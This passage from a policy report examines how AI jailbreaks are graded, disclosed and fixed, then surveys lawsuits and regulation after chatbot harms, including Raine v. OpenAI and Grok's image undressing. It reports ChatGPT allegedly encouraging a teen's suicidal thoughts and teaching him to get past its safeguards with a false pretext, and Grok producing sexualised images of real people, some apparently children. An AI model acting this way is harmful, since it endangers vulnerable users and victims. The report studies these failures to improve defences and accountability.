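| Diffusion | One sophisticated team, up to anyone who can copy a published prompt | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponisation |

Depth is a useful addition because an attacker gains much more from a model that will carry out a series of steps than from one that answers a question. AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 worked at first only for single exchanges, but within days it also worked for longer tasks. The CJS scale might register this as greater capability gain or breadth, while the CNAS scheme records depth directly. But CNAS offers no points or formula, so two officials could agree on all four descriptions and still disagree about whether to take a model offline.

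Most of the CNAS proposal concerns who would apply the scheme. CAISI and the National Security Agency would run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. Government specialists would reproduce each attack, try variations and test it on other companies' models. They would then assess its severity, inform the rest of the government and authorise public disclosure when it was safe. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

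In June this process would have produced an independent comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models, which officials did not have when they acted. But it would not remove every conflict of interest. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, so a secretary who had already taken a public position could pressure the graders. Researchers might also have to wait for officials instead of companies before publishing.

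### Developers as graders of their own products

The CJS draft does not assign the grading to an independent body, and developers already grade the jailbreaks that outsiders send them. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to announce that their models withstood outside attacks. Barton-Cooper works for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, an organisation that tests models for several developers. Gleave reports that these developers listen to findings but dispute the severity, set the repair schedule themselves and do not guarantee any action.

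The rule against lowering a level stops a developer from arguing a level down after the scores have been added, but the developer can still give low scores in the first place. It has the most room to do this with capability gain, because a zero there ends the scoring. A rival company would have an incentive to give high scores. Amazon, for example, sells its own models, though it also invests in Anthropic.

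Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules in enough detail for an expert to apply them. Researchers could appeal a grade to an independent specialist, and the developer's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule that specialist. The developer would also publish how often it overruled the specialist, which would expose habitual undergrading.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a newsletter for security professionals, suggests giving the scale to an outside standards body, preferably OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in the outcome, but the project's members also include people from US government agencies, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. An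 earlier scheme, described in *Jailbreak Evaluation* on the site 0din.ai, also measures how widely a jailbreak affects different models. None of the four CJS axes measures this, although a technique that works on five companies' products has to be fixed separately in each.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, followed in the autumn with a proposal to grade jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum's six members are the four companies named as drafters of the CJS scale, plus OpenAI and Meta, so the proposal could bring more developers under one scale. It is not yet clear which members will use it to rate jailbreaks of their own models. Even if all six do, the companies that make the models will still control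 the scale unless they let outsiders help run it.

### A baseline that moves

A jailbreak's CJS level can fall even if the developer never fixes it, because as rival models improve, the jailbreak gives attackers less help that they couldn't get elsewhere. This makes sense when officials are deciding whether to withdraw a single product, since a withdrawal mainly hurts honest users if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

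Rating a jailbreak by its capability gain over existing tools can be misleading about the industry as a whole. Suppose two companies release models that can find a kind of flaw no other tool can find, and each model has a working jailbreak. If each model's grader counts the other jailbroken model as an existing tool, both jailbreaks have zero capability gain. Both companies then report CJS-0, although the public has gained a dangerous new ability.

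Ignoring jailbroken rivals would cause the opposite error. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its test, reports that its attacks failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but broke the safeguards of both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 per model. An attacker who can spend $300 can get help from those two models, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds only what Fable 5 can do beyond them. A grader could publish two figures, one measuring the jailbreak against rival products whose safeguards still work and one against everything an attacker can get. An independent grader could also rate a jailbreak once for all the models it affects.

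A run of falling CJS levels could mean that safeguards are improving, or that dangerous abilities have spread to so many products that no single jailbreak makes much difference.

### What a single level leaves out

A total doesn't show where a jailbreak's points came from. A jailbreak that offers a large capability gain but remains secret can have the same total as one that offers a modest gain but is widely shared on social media. The developer has time to repair the secret one carefully but has to block the public one within hours. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* makes a similar objection to single success rates and recommends reporting harm, cost and sensitivity to the test's settings separately. Publishing the four CJS scores next to the level would solve much of this problem.

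The scale also omits the setting in which someone uses the model. Resilient Cyber points out that a jailbroken customer service chatbot and a jailbroken agent with access to a company's live systems pose very different risks, even if the technique is identical. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) takes the setting into account by grading the worst action an AI agent took, on a scale from L0 to L6. An agent that ignores the attack scores L0, while one that sends private content to an outside address and then deletes the record scores L6. In one test, this method showed that a defence with no recorded successful attacks had still let the agent act outside the scope of its task. But this method can rate only attacks that someone has carried out, while the CJS scale can rate a new technique before anyone misuses it.

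Software security has long faced this difficulty. Its standard scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates from 0 to 10 how bad a flaw could be, but does not measure whether attackers are using it. Many organisations used the score to decide what to repair first, and Resilient Cyber cites research in which this worked no better than picking flaws at random. The US cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores.

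The CJS scale also has no axis for whether attackers are actually using a jailbreak. Developers are well placed to add this evidence because they can search their own records for a reported technique.

### Hacking, biology and self-harm

Anthropic designed the CJS scale for hacking, and some of its rules would give poor results in other fields. The scale reserves its highest capability score for help that matters to experts, but Anthropic designed its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons mainly to stop novices. A jailbreak that gave a novice a competent student's skills might score low on the CJS scale and still be very dangerous in biology.

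Rating jailbreaks by breadth also causes problems. A hacking technique that works on only one flaw usually does limited damage, and programmers can repair the flaw. But a technique that reveals how to make one pathogen could contribute to many deaths, and there is no equivalent repair for the human immune system. A grader could raise the level by judgement, but a scale is poorly suited to a field if graders must correct it for that field's worst cases.

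The zero-gain rule would remove nearly all self-harm cases, because much of the information about methods is already public and a chatbot that encourages a suicidal person gives them no new capability. The harm depends on who the user is and how the conversation develops. A suitable scale would have to measure how long the chatbot kept encouraging the user, how clearly the user was at risk and whether the chatbot offered help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support extending the work behind the CJS scale to other catastrophic risks, which would require developers to rewrite the scoring rules with specialists in each field.

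### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

| Developer and subject | Who can report | Payment | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, mass-casualty weapons | Applicants whom the company accepts | Bounty | No disclosure without the company's consent |
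| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Publication allowed after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | Their programmes for security flaws, if they have one, exclude jailbreaks | None for jailbreaks | No specific terms |

Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 runs on HackerOne and lets researchers tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to the pressure Anthropic came under in June. The danger of the information may also help explain why Anthropic's weapons programme is more secretive, since nobody can take back published instructions for a weapon the way programmers can repair a published software flaw. This justifies keeping harmful answers secret, but it does not explain why the weapons programme also forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed.

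Google argues that solving such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but cannot describe the technique that produced it, and gets no confirmation that anyone has read the complaint. SpaceXAI asks for reports by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak, with partly blacked-out evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

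An email may go unanswered only because a small team was busy. Companies may also have a legal motive for silence, because acknowledging a report adds to the written record of a model's dangers. Legal scholars have warned that such records could later help injured people prove that the developer was negligent.

### From report to repair

If a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent, and OpenAI or Anthropic accepts her into its programme for weapons-related jailbreaks, she signs a non-disclosure agreement before submitting her prompts and the chatbot's answers. Company staff grade them against rules she cannot see. They also decide whether she gets paid, when to repair the safeguard and whether she may ever mention the jailbreak. If it also works on a rival's chatbot, the agreement does not clearly allow her to warn the rival.

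If no programme accepts a researcher who has found a jailbreak, she can try to find the right employee through personal contacts. She can also post the jailbreak online, as some researchers do to get attention or force a fix, but attackers may use it before the company reacts. Anthropic has warned that people may sell jailbreaks on the black market if there are no well-paid legitimate channels, although its own most open channel pays nothing.

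Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation about its problems. Software researchers traditionally accepted a temporary embargo instead, keeping quiet for a few months while the company fixed the flaw and then publishing. During the embargo, they could still warn other affected companies privately.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI developers to return to this model. Agreements would still cover complete prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a set period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover every major kind of harm.

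For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would check researchers' identities, grade their reports with specialists' help and alert all the affected companies and government bodies at once. After the embargo, it would help the researchers publish and pay them from a fund that developers pay into. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long repairs took. Anyone could then compare repair times with the time between releases, which is currently impossible for most products. A clearinghouse would be an attractive target for hackers because it would hold working attacks on many models.

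The idea has a precedent in software security, where the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated repairs between researchers and companies since 1988. In September 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *From bugs to bypasses*, which explores how far the disclosure of software flaws can serve as a model for AI safeguards. Earlier that year, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, proposed a standard report form and rules for testers, company programmes that accept reports of a broad range of flaws and protect researchers legally, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected.

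Researchers from several American universities built part of a reporting system for AI flaws in July 2026. Their free tool, FLARE-AI, sends reports to the CERT Coordination Center, but developers can still ignore them.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to patch than a bug

A programmer can usually fix a software bug by changing particular lines of code, then run the attack again to check that it fails. A jailbreak has no such lines to change, so the developer has to retrain the model or a classifier on examples. The retrained system may block the reported prompt but let through a variation of it. It may also block more harmless requests, as Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 did. A software repair can break other features too, but programmers can usually correct that without reopening the original flaw. With a classifier, blocking fewer harmless requests often means letting more harmful ones through.

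Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue, against Google, that developers may still be able to block a whole family of jailbreaks at once, and note that some methods need only a few examples to do so.

A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can protect every user from a jailbreak at once without publishing the repair. Ordinary software is harder to repair in this respect, because customers have to install the update and attackers can study it to work out what was wrong. With open-weight models, nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore recommends considering, before releasing details of a weakness, whether a developer can patch it and whether it also affects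 other models.

These differences affect how long an embargo should last. A 90-day embargo is common in software, but OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. A researcher who waited 90 days might publish after most users had moved to a new model. If the jailbreak still worked on the new model, the company would have had three months and a full training cycle to fix it. A shorter embargo for hosted chatbots, with extensions for dangerous cases, would give outsiders more current evidence.

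### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Jailbreaking a chatbot normally breaks its terms of use, even if the tester wants to help. Many software companies offer researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against anyone who follows published testing rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes.

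A useful safe harbour for chatbot testing would also have to protect researchers' accounts. Monitoring that slows down attackers can also get a researcher banned halfway through a test or reported to the police. Companies cannot exempt everyone who claims to be testing, since attackers would make the same claim. Registering researchers beforehand would help, though it would exclude people who find a jailbreak by accident. A company could protect those people by promising not to penalise anyone who reported a jailbreak promptly and did not use or spread the harmful answers.

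Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, so it would not protect a researcher who tried the same technique on a rival's chatbot, or stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Laws or official guidance could close these gaps, and a clearinghouse could negotiate one set of rules with all participating developers.

### Sharing jailbreaks between developers

Developers can also warn each other directly. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities, weaknesses in their models and threats from attackers. They have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. A company that receives a jailbreak can test its own models against it and train its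 safeguards before an attacker tries the same technique.

The agreement limits members to using the information for purposes such as improving safeguards or preparing for incidents. This protects commercial secrets and helps the companies avoid breaking competition law. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also argues for keeping voluntary sharing separate from the incident reports that some laws require. If telling a competitor about a near miss automatically triggered a report to a regulator, companies would share less. This is plausible, although the companies that wrote the agreement also have an interest in keeping their legal duties narrow.

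The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements, but it has not said how many jailbreaks members exchanged or how quickly they acted on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish figures on how much members use the channel. Amazon and Anthropic both belonged to the Forum, but this did not prevent the dispute over Fable 5. The agreement was voluntary and could not stop Amazon from taking its concerns to the government.

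No Chinese developer is a member of the Forum, and neither is SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was one of the two models that FAR.AI jailbroke for under $300. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier companies and is exploring how to share it with governments.

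## Lawsuits and bans after people were harmed

Since 2024, people harmed by chatbots have sued, as have victims' families. Prosecutors have investigated the companies, and legislators have written new rules. Most of these actions followed suicides, a mass shooting or the creation of sexual images without consent. A few judges and governments acted within days or weeks, but the first suit against OpenAI over this kind of harm has been going on for 15 months.

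### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a California teenager, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT isolated Adam from the people close to him, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls it the first suit of its kind against the company.

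The parents claim that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users of the danger. In their complaint, they cite the company's own records to allege that its software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nobody stepped in. If so, the software detected the danger, but the product failed to respond properly.

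Adam sometimes got answers by giving a false reason for his questions. His parents say he learned this jailbreak from ChatGPT itself, which had told him what kind of reason would work.

In October 2025 the parents added a more serious accusation, that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules on self-harm before Adam's death. They say the company had once instructed its models to refuse conversations about self-harm, and later instructed them to keep talking. There is a reasonable case for that change, because a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person alone at the worst moment, but it requires the model to stay safe for as long as the conversation lasts.

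### Safeguards in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post called *Helping people when they need it most*, acknowledging that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but give a harmful answer many messages later.

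Long conversations would be risky even if a chatbot's safeguards did not degrade, because each message is another chance for them to fail. Repeated jailbreak attempts tend to succeed eventually for the same reason. If a chatbot handles 99.5% of sensitive messages safely, a user who sends 200 of them has about a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, assuming failures are independent. Degradation makes this worse because the failures come late in the conversation, when the user may be most dependent on the chatbot.

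OpenAI reported progress that October in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. On a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the version released in August. In long conversations it was more than 95% reliable. OpenAI designed and scored these tests itself. It chose hard cases, so the 9% failure rate does not show how often the model fails in ordinary use. Even a very low failure rate would matter, because the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which with 800 million users is about 1.2 million people a week.

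### The defence that the user broke the rules

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025, calling Adam's death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

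OpenAI also blamed misuse, arguing that Adam had broken three rules in its terms. The terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and they prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its protective measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as the company had programmed it to work.

The 100 referrals show that the safeguard often worked, and a jury may see them as a sign that OpenAI was careful. But a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still give dangerous information on another occasion, so the referrals do not settle the matter for either side. OpenAI's reply to GAO had the same weakness, because it also counted responses one by one.

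### Who should answer for a foreseeable bypass

Under strict product liability, a company pays for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. California courts use two tests for a defective design. A product is defective under the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and under the second if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. The Raines' argument relies on the first test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

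Both tests cover misuse that the company could reasonably foresee. Carmakers, for example, have to design for crashes even though drivers are not supposed to crash. The families can therefore argue that OpenAI's terms, which prohibit bypassing its safeguards, show that it expected people to try. Researchers had also published thousands of jailbreaks by 2025. A contract with a teenager offers little protection in any case, because California lets minors withdraw from most contracts.

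OpenAI's best reply is that a user who lies about his purpose withholds information the model needs to decide whether to answer. A novelist and a person in danger may ask the same question, and a chatbot that refused both would fail many honest users. The company can also point out that no developer knows how to make a model that nobody can jailbreak, so counting every successful bypass as proof of a defect would make every chatbot on the market defective.

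This reply is convincing for a new and difficult jailbreak, but much less so for a simple one that the developer already knows about. A court could ask whether the developer knew of that kind of bypass, whether a fix existed and how many harmless requests the fix would have blocked. This test would reward developers for not knowing about bypasses, but the court could prevent that by treating them as knowing whatever was in the reports researchers sent them.

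OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. Courts have long distinguished between products and ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who became critically ill after relying on a mushroom guide, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court accepted that aeronautical charts might be different, since pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot has features of both ideas and products. A false statement about mushrooms resembles the book's contents, but a memory that stores a user's secrets and a tone that keeps him talking are design choices.

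Even if ChatGPT is a service, the families can still sue for negligence, which depends on whether OpenAI behaved as a reasonably careful company would. American judges sometimes express this as a formula. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose cost *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a stricter check on long, high-risk conversations would cost $30 million a year, including the harm from false positives, and prevent five deaths. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the check would avoid $50 million in losses, and leaving it out would be negligent. If it prevented only two deaths, leaving it out would be reasonable. Most of the evidence for such numbers is in the company's records, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways outsiders can get those records.

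Negligence also requires a legal duty to the person harmed. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT to those pastors. However, the Raines allege that the chatbot actively encouraged their son, which goes beyond a failure to refer.

California's comparative fault rules let a jury divide the blame between the user and the developer. If it set the damages at $10 million and found the user 40% responsible and the developer 60%, the family would receive $6 million from the developer. This seems the best way to treat a foreseeable bypass of safeguards, because it accounts for the user's choice and still holds the company responsible for leaving a known gap open.

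### The San Francisco cases

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy combined Raine with 11 other suits from around California in one coordinated proceeding, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Murphy put the cases on hold until they had a new judge, which delayed the Raines' case even though they had sued first. Coordination should still save time overall, since one judge can decide shared questions once for all the cases.

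The Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, from lawyers for some of the families, says the coordinated suits concern GPT-4o. The petition for coordination objected to features of the product including its persistent memory, human-like manner, tendency to agree with users and constant encouragement to keep talking. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, ten days after Murphy's order.

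By December 2026 the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman. A central question is still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, a year after Adam Raine. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*) that the chatbot had led Mathias to believe a person of his character was bound to suffer. The family alleges that when Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. The conversations took place months after OpenAI reported its improvements, and presumably with a newer model. If the allegations are true, the improvements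 did not protect every user who needed them, though one case cannot show whether such failures have become rarer.

### Other rulings and a settlement

The closest precedent comes from a suit against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

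Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, and did not disclose the terms. The settlement spared the families a trial, but no jury or appeals court tested Conway's reasoning. Other judges may consider her decision but do not have to follow it.

OpenAI has also failed to stop a federal lawsuit over a murder-suicide involving a mentally unwell man who had used ChatGPT. The company argued that the suit was too similar to one in state court. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument in April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. His ruling was about where the case could proceed, so it gives little indication of who will win.

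The fastest order came in a stalking case. A woman told OpenAI in April 2026 that her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her, and the company suspended his account on 8 April. She sued the next day, fearing he would get it back. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A judge can act this quickly when the danger comes from one known person and the remedy is simple. The order did not stop the man from opening another account or using a rival chatbot.

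### Florida after the university shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. He had used ChatGPT beforehand, and some of the victims' families say it helped him plan the attack. A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation and demanded OpenAI's training materials and internal policies, according to Hoodline (2026). Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said ChatGPT only provided factual information.

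A prosecutor has a harder case to make than a family suing the company, because helping with a crime normally counts as a crime only if the helper intended it, and a company that never knew of the gunman's plans did not intend them. In September 2026 Uthmeier proposed a law that would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal suggests that he sees a gap in existing law.

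Florida also brought a civil suit on 1 June 2026, the first by any state against OpenAI. Its claims include product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Uthmeier sued Altman personally as well as the company. The case was in federal court for part of the summer, until a judge sent it back to state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

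On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply before any trial. It would require OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop misrepresenting how safe the product is, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

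This request addresses the pace of releases more directly than anything else in the lawsuits, because it would delay new models until outside safeguards are in place. It is also very broad, since a county court in Florida would be restricting development for users worldwide. The court would also need to define what counts as an independent guardrail. Much of the evidence in the motion concerns OpenAI's agents breaking into computer systems, which is a different failure from a chatbot answering a future gunman.

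The victims' own suits are in federal court. In September OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses facts to commit a crime (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The widow of one victim has replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

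OpenAI's terms are of little use against these plaintiffs, because the people who died at the university had no agreement with the company about the gunman's use of ChatGPT. But the link between the chatbot and the harm is weaker than in Raine, because a person decided to kill others. Courts usually hold the killer responsible, rather than the company, unless the company could have foreseen the crime. The conversations will matter most here, because a question about when a building is busy is a warning sign mainly when it follows a threat.

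### Iowa and the deception claims

On 14 October 2026, Iowa and seven other states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, using the same lawyers and repeating many of the same passages in their complaints. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main accusation is that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful. The states cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and failures to discourage violence and suicide. They also say that some guardrails are easy to get around and that OpenAI rushed releases without enough safety testing. Iowa added a claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

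Iowa's deception claim avoids some of the difficulties in Raine because the state can focus on what OpenAI told the public and how the product behaved, without having to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Jailbreak tests are useful evidence for such a claim, since a company that promises strong protection may have misled its customers if testers can bypass that protection in minutes.

OpenAI can answer that it has been open about the limits of its safeguards. It admitted in 2025 that they weaken in long conversations, and its system cards include the jailbreaks that testers find. The states would presumably reply that parents do not read system cards. A company can also settle a deception claim by promising less. If OpenAI put a clearer warning on ChatGPT, its advertising in Iowa would be more accurate, but its safeguards would not improve.

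### California's companion-chatbot law

California took a more direct approach with Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Customer service bots and many video game characters are exempt. The definition depends on what a system can do, so a general chatbot such as ChatGPT could fall under it even if the company does not sell it as a companion.

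The operator of a companion chatbot has four main duties:

- It must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled.
- It must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services, and publish the details.
- For users it knows to be minors, it must give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.
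- From July 2027 it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how many times it referred users to crisis services.

Anyone injured because an operator broke these rules can sue for a court order, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. A family therefore does not need to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product, but it still has to show that the violation caused its injury.

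The law sets no standard for how well the procedure must work. An operator could refer a user to a crisis line a hundred times, as OpenAI says ChatGPT did with Adam Raine, and its chatbot could still give harmful answers after a long conversation. The annual reports will not show how well the procedure works, because a high number of referrals could mean good detection or many users in danger. The state would learn much more if operators had to test their safeguards in long conversations and publish the failure rate.

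The duties to minors have another gap, since they apply only if the operator knows the user's age. A teenager who claims to be 18 may not get the reminders. An operator that checks ages carefully takes on more duties than one that does not ask, so a law meant to protect children gives operators a reason not to check.

### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that they could reply to a photo of almost anyone and have the chatbot Grok undress the person. Grok's developer, xAI (now SpaceXAI), had added an image-editing feature that turned ordinary photos of women into pictures of them in bikinis or transparent clothing, which Grok then posted publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. Most users did not need a jailbreak, because Grok complied with direct requests.

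CCDH, the campaign group that had posed as teenagers in its test of ten chatbots, examined 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, or roughly 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children. The estimate for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by a fifth in either direction. CCDH did not look at the prompts and could not tell how many pictures began as photos of real people, but even a small fraction would mean a very large number of victims.

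### How well xAI's restrictions held

On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image feature on the network to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could misuse it and made them easier to identify, but subscribers could still misuse it, and free users could still use the separate Grok app and website. The British prime minister's office objected that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

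On 14 January X went further, saying it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing. It also promised to block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

Reuters then tested the chatbot with photos of its own reporters, who stated in many of the prompts that the person in the picture had not consented.

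| Dates of the Reuters tests | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January 2026 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January 2026 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The fall from 82% to 67% may reflect better safeguards, but a difference of that size could also arise by chance in samples this small. Reuters found that Grok's public account no longer produced such pictures in the same large numbers, so the restriction had worked much better in public than in private chats. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar prompts, so xAI could have had a much stronger safeguard from the start.

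### What the regulators did

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed a day later, about two weeks after the pictures began to spread. Both countries restored access within a few weeks, after X promised more safeguards. A national block is crude because it also stops people who use the chatbot for homework, but it gave these governments leverage.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. The Online Safety Act allows it to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. But Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of the images on the separate Grok service, because of the way the Act applies to chatbots. The January restrictions worked badly on that service, though fairly well on X.

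California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an investigation on 14 January and two days later ordered xAI to stop producing the images. The European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess the risks of new features. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in early February as part of a wider criminal investigation.

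These authorities used existing laws, most of which concern platforms or the people who share illegal images. The European Union has since banned the tools themselves. Its ban on "nudification" apps has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026) and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Legislators added the ban to the EU's AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July.

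The difficult cases will be general image editors that can undress people but are not meant to. When the European Parliament voted for a ban in March 2026, it wanted to exempt systems with effective safety measures against such images. The exception is sensible, because without it a single jailbreak could make any image editor illegal, but someone has to decide how effective the measures must be. Grok's 67% would surely fail. A system that produced one such image in 10,000 attempts would be much harder to judge, especially if users made millions of attempts a day.

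### From harm to binding rule

Binding measures came between about two weeks and nearly two years after the harm, and some of the harm has not led to a final decision.

| Harm | Official response | Time since the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Grok images, from late December 2025 | Indonesia blocks Grok, January 2026 | About 2 weeks |
| Grok images, from late December 2025 | EU ban applies, December 2026 | About 11 months |
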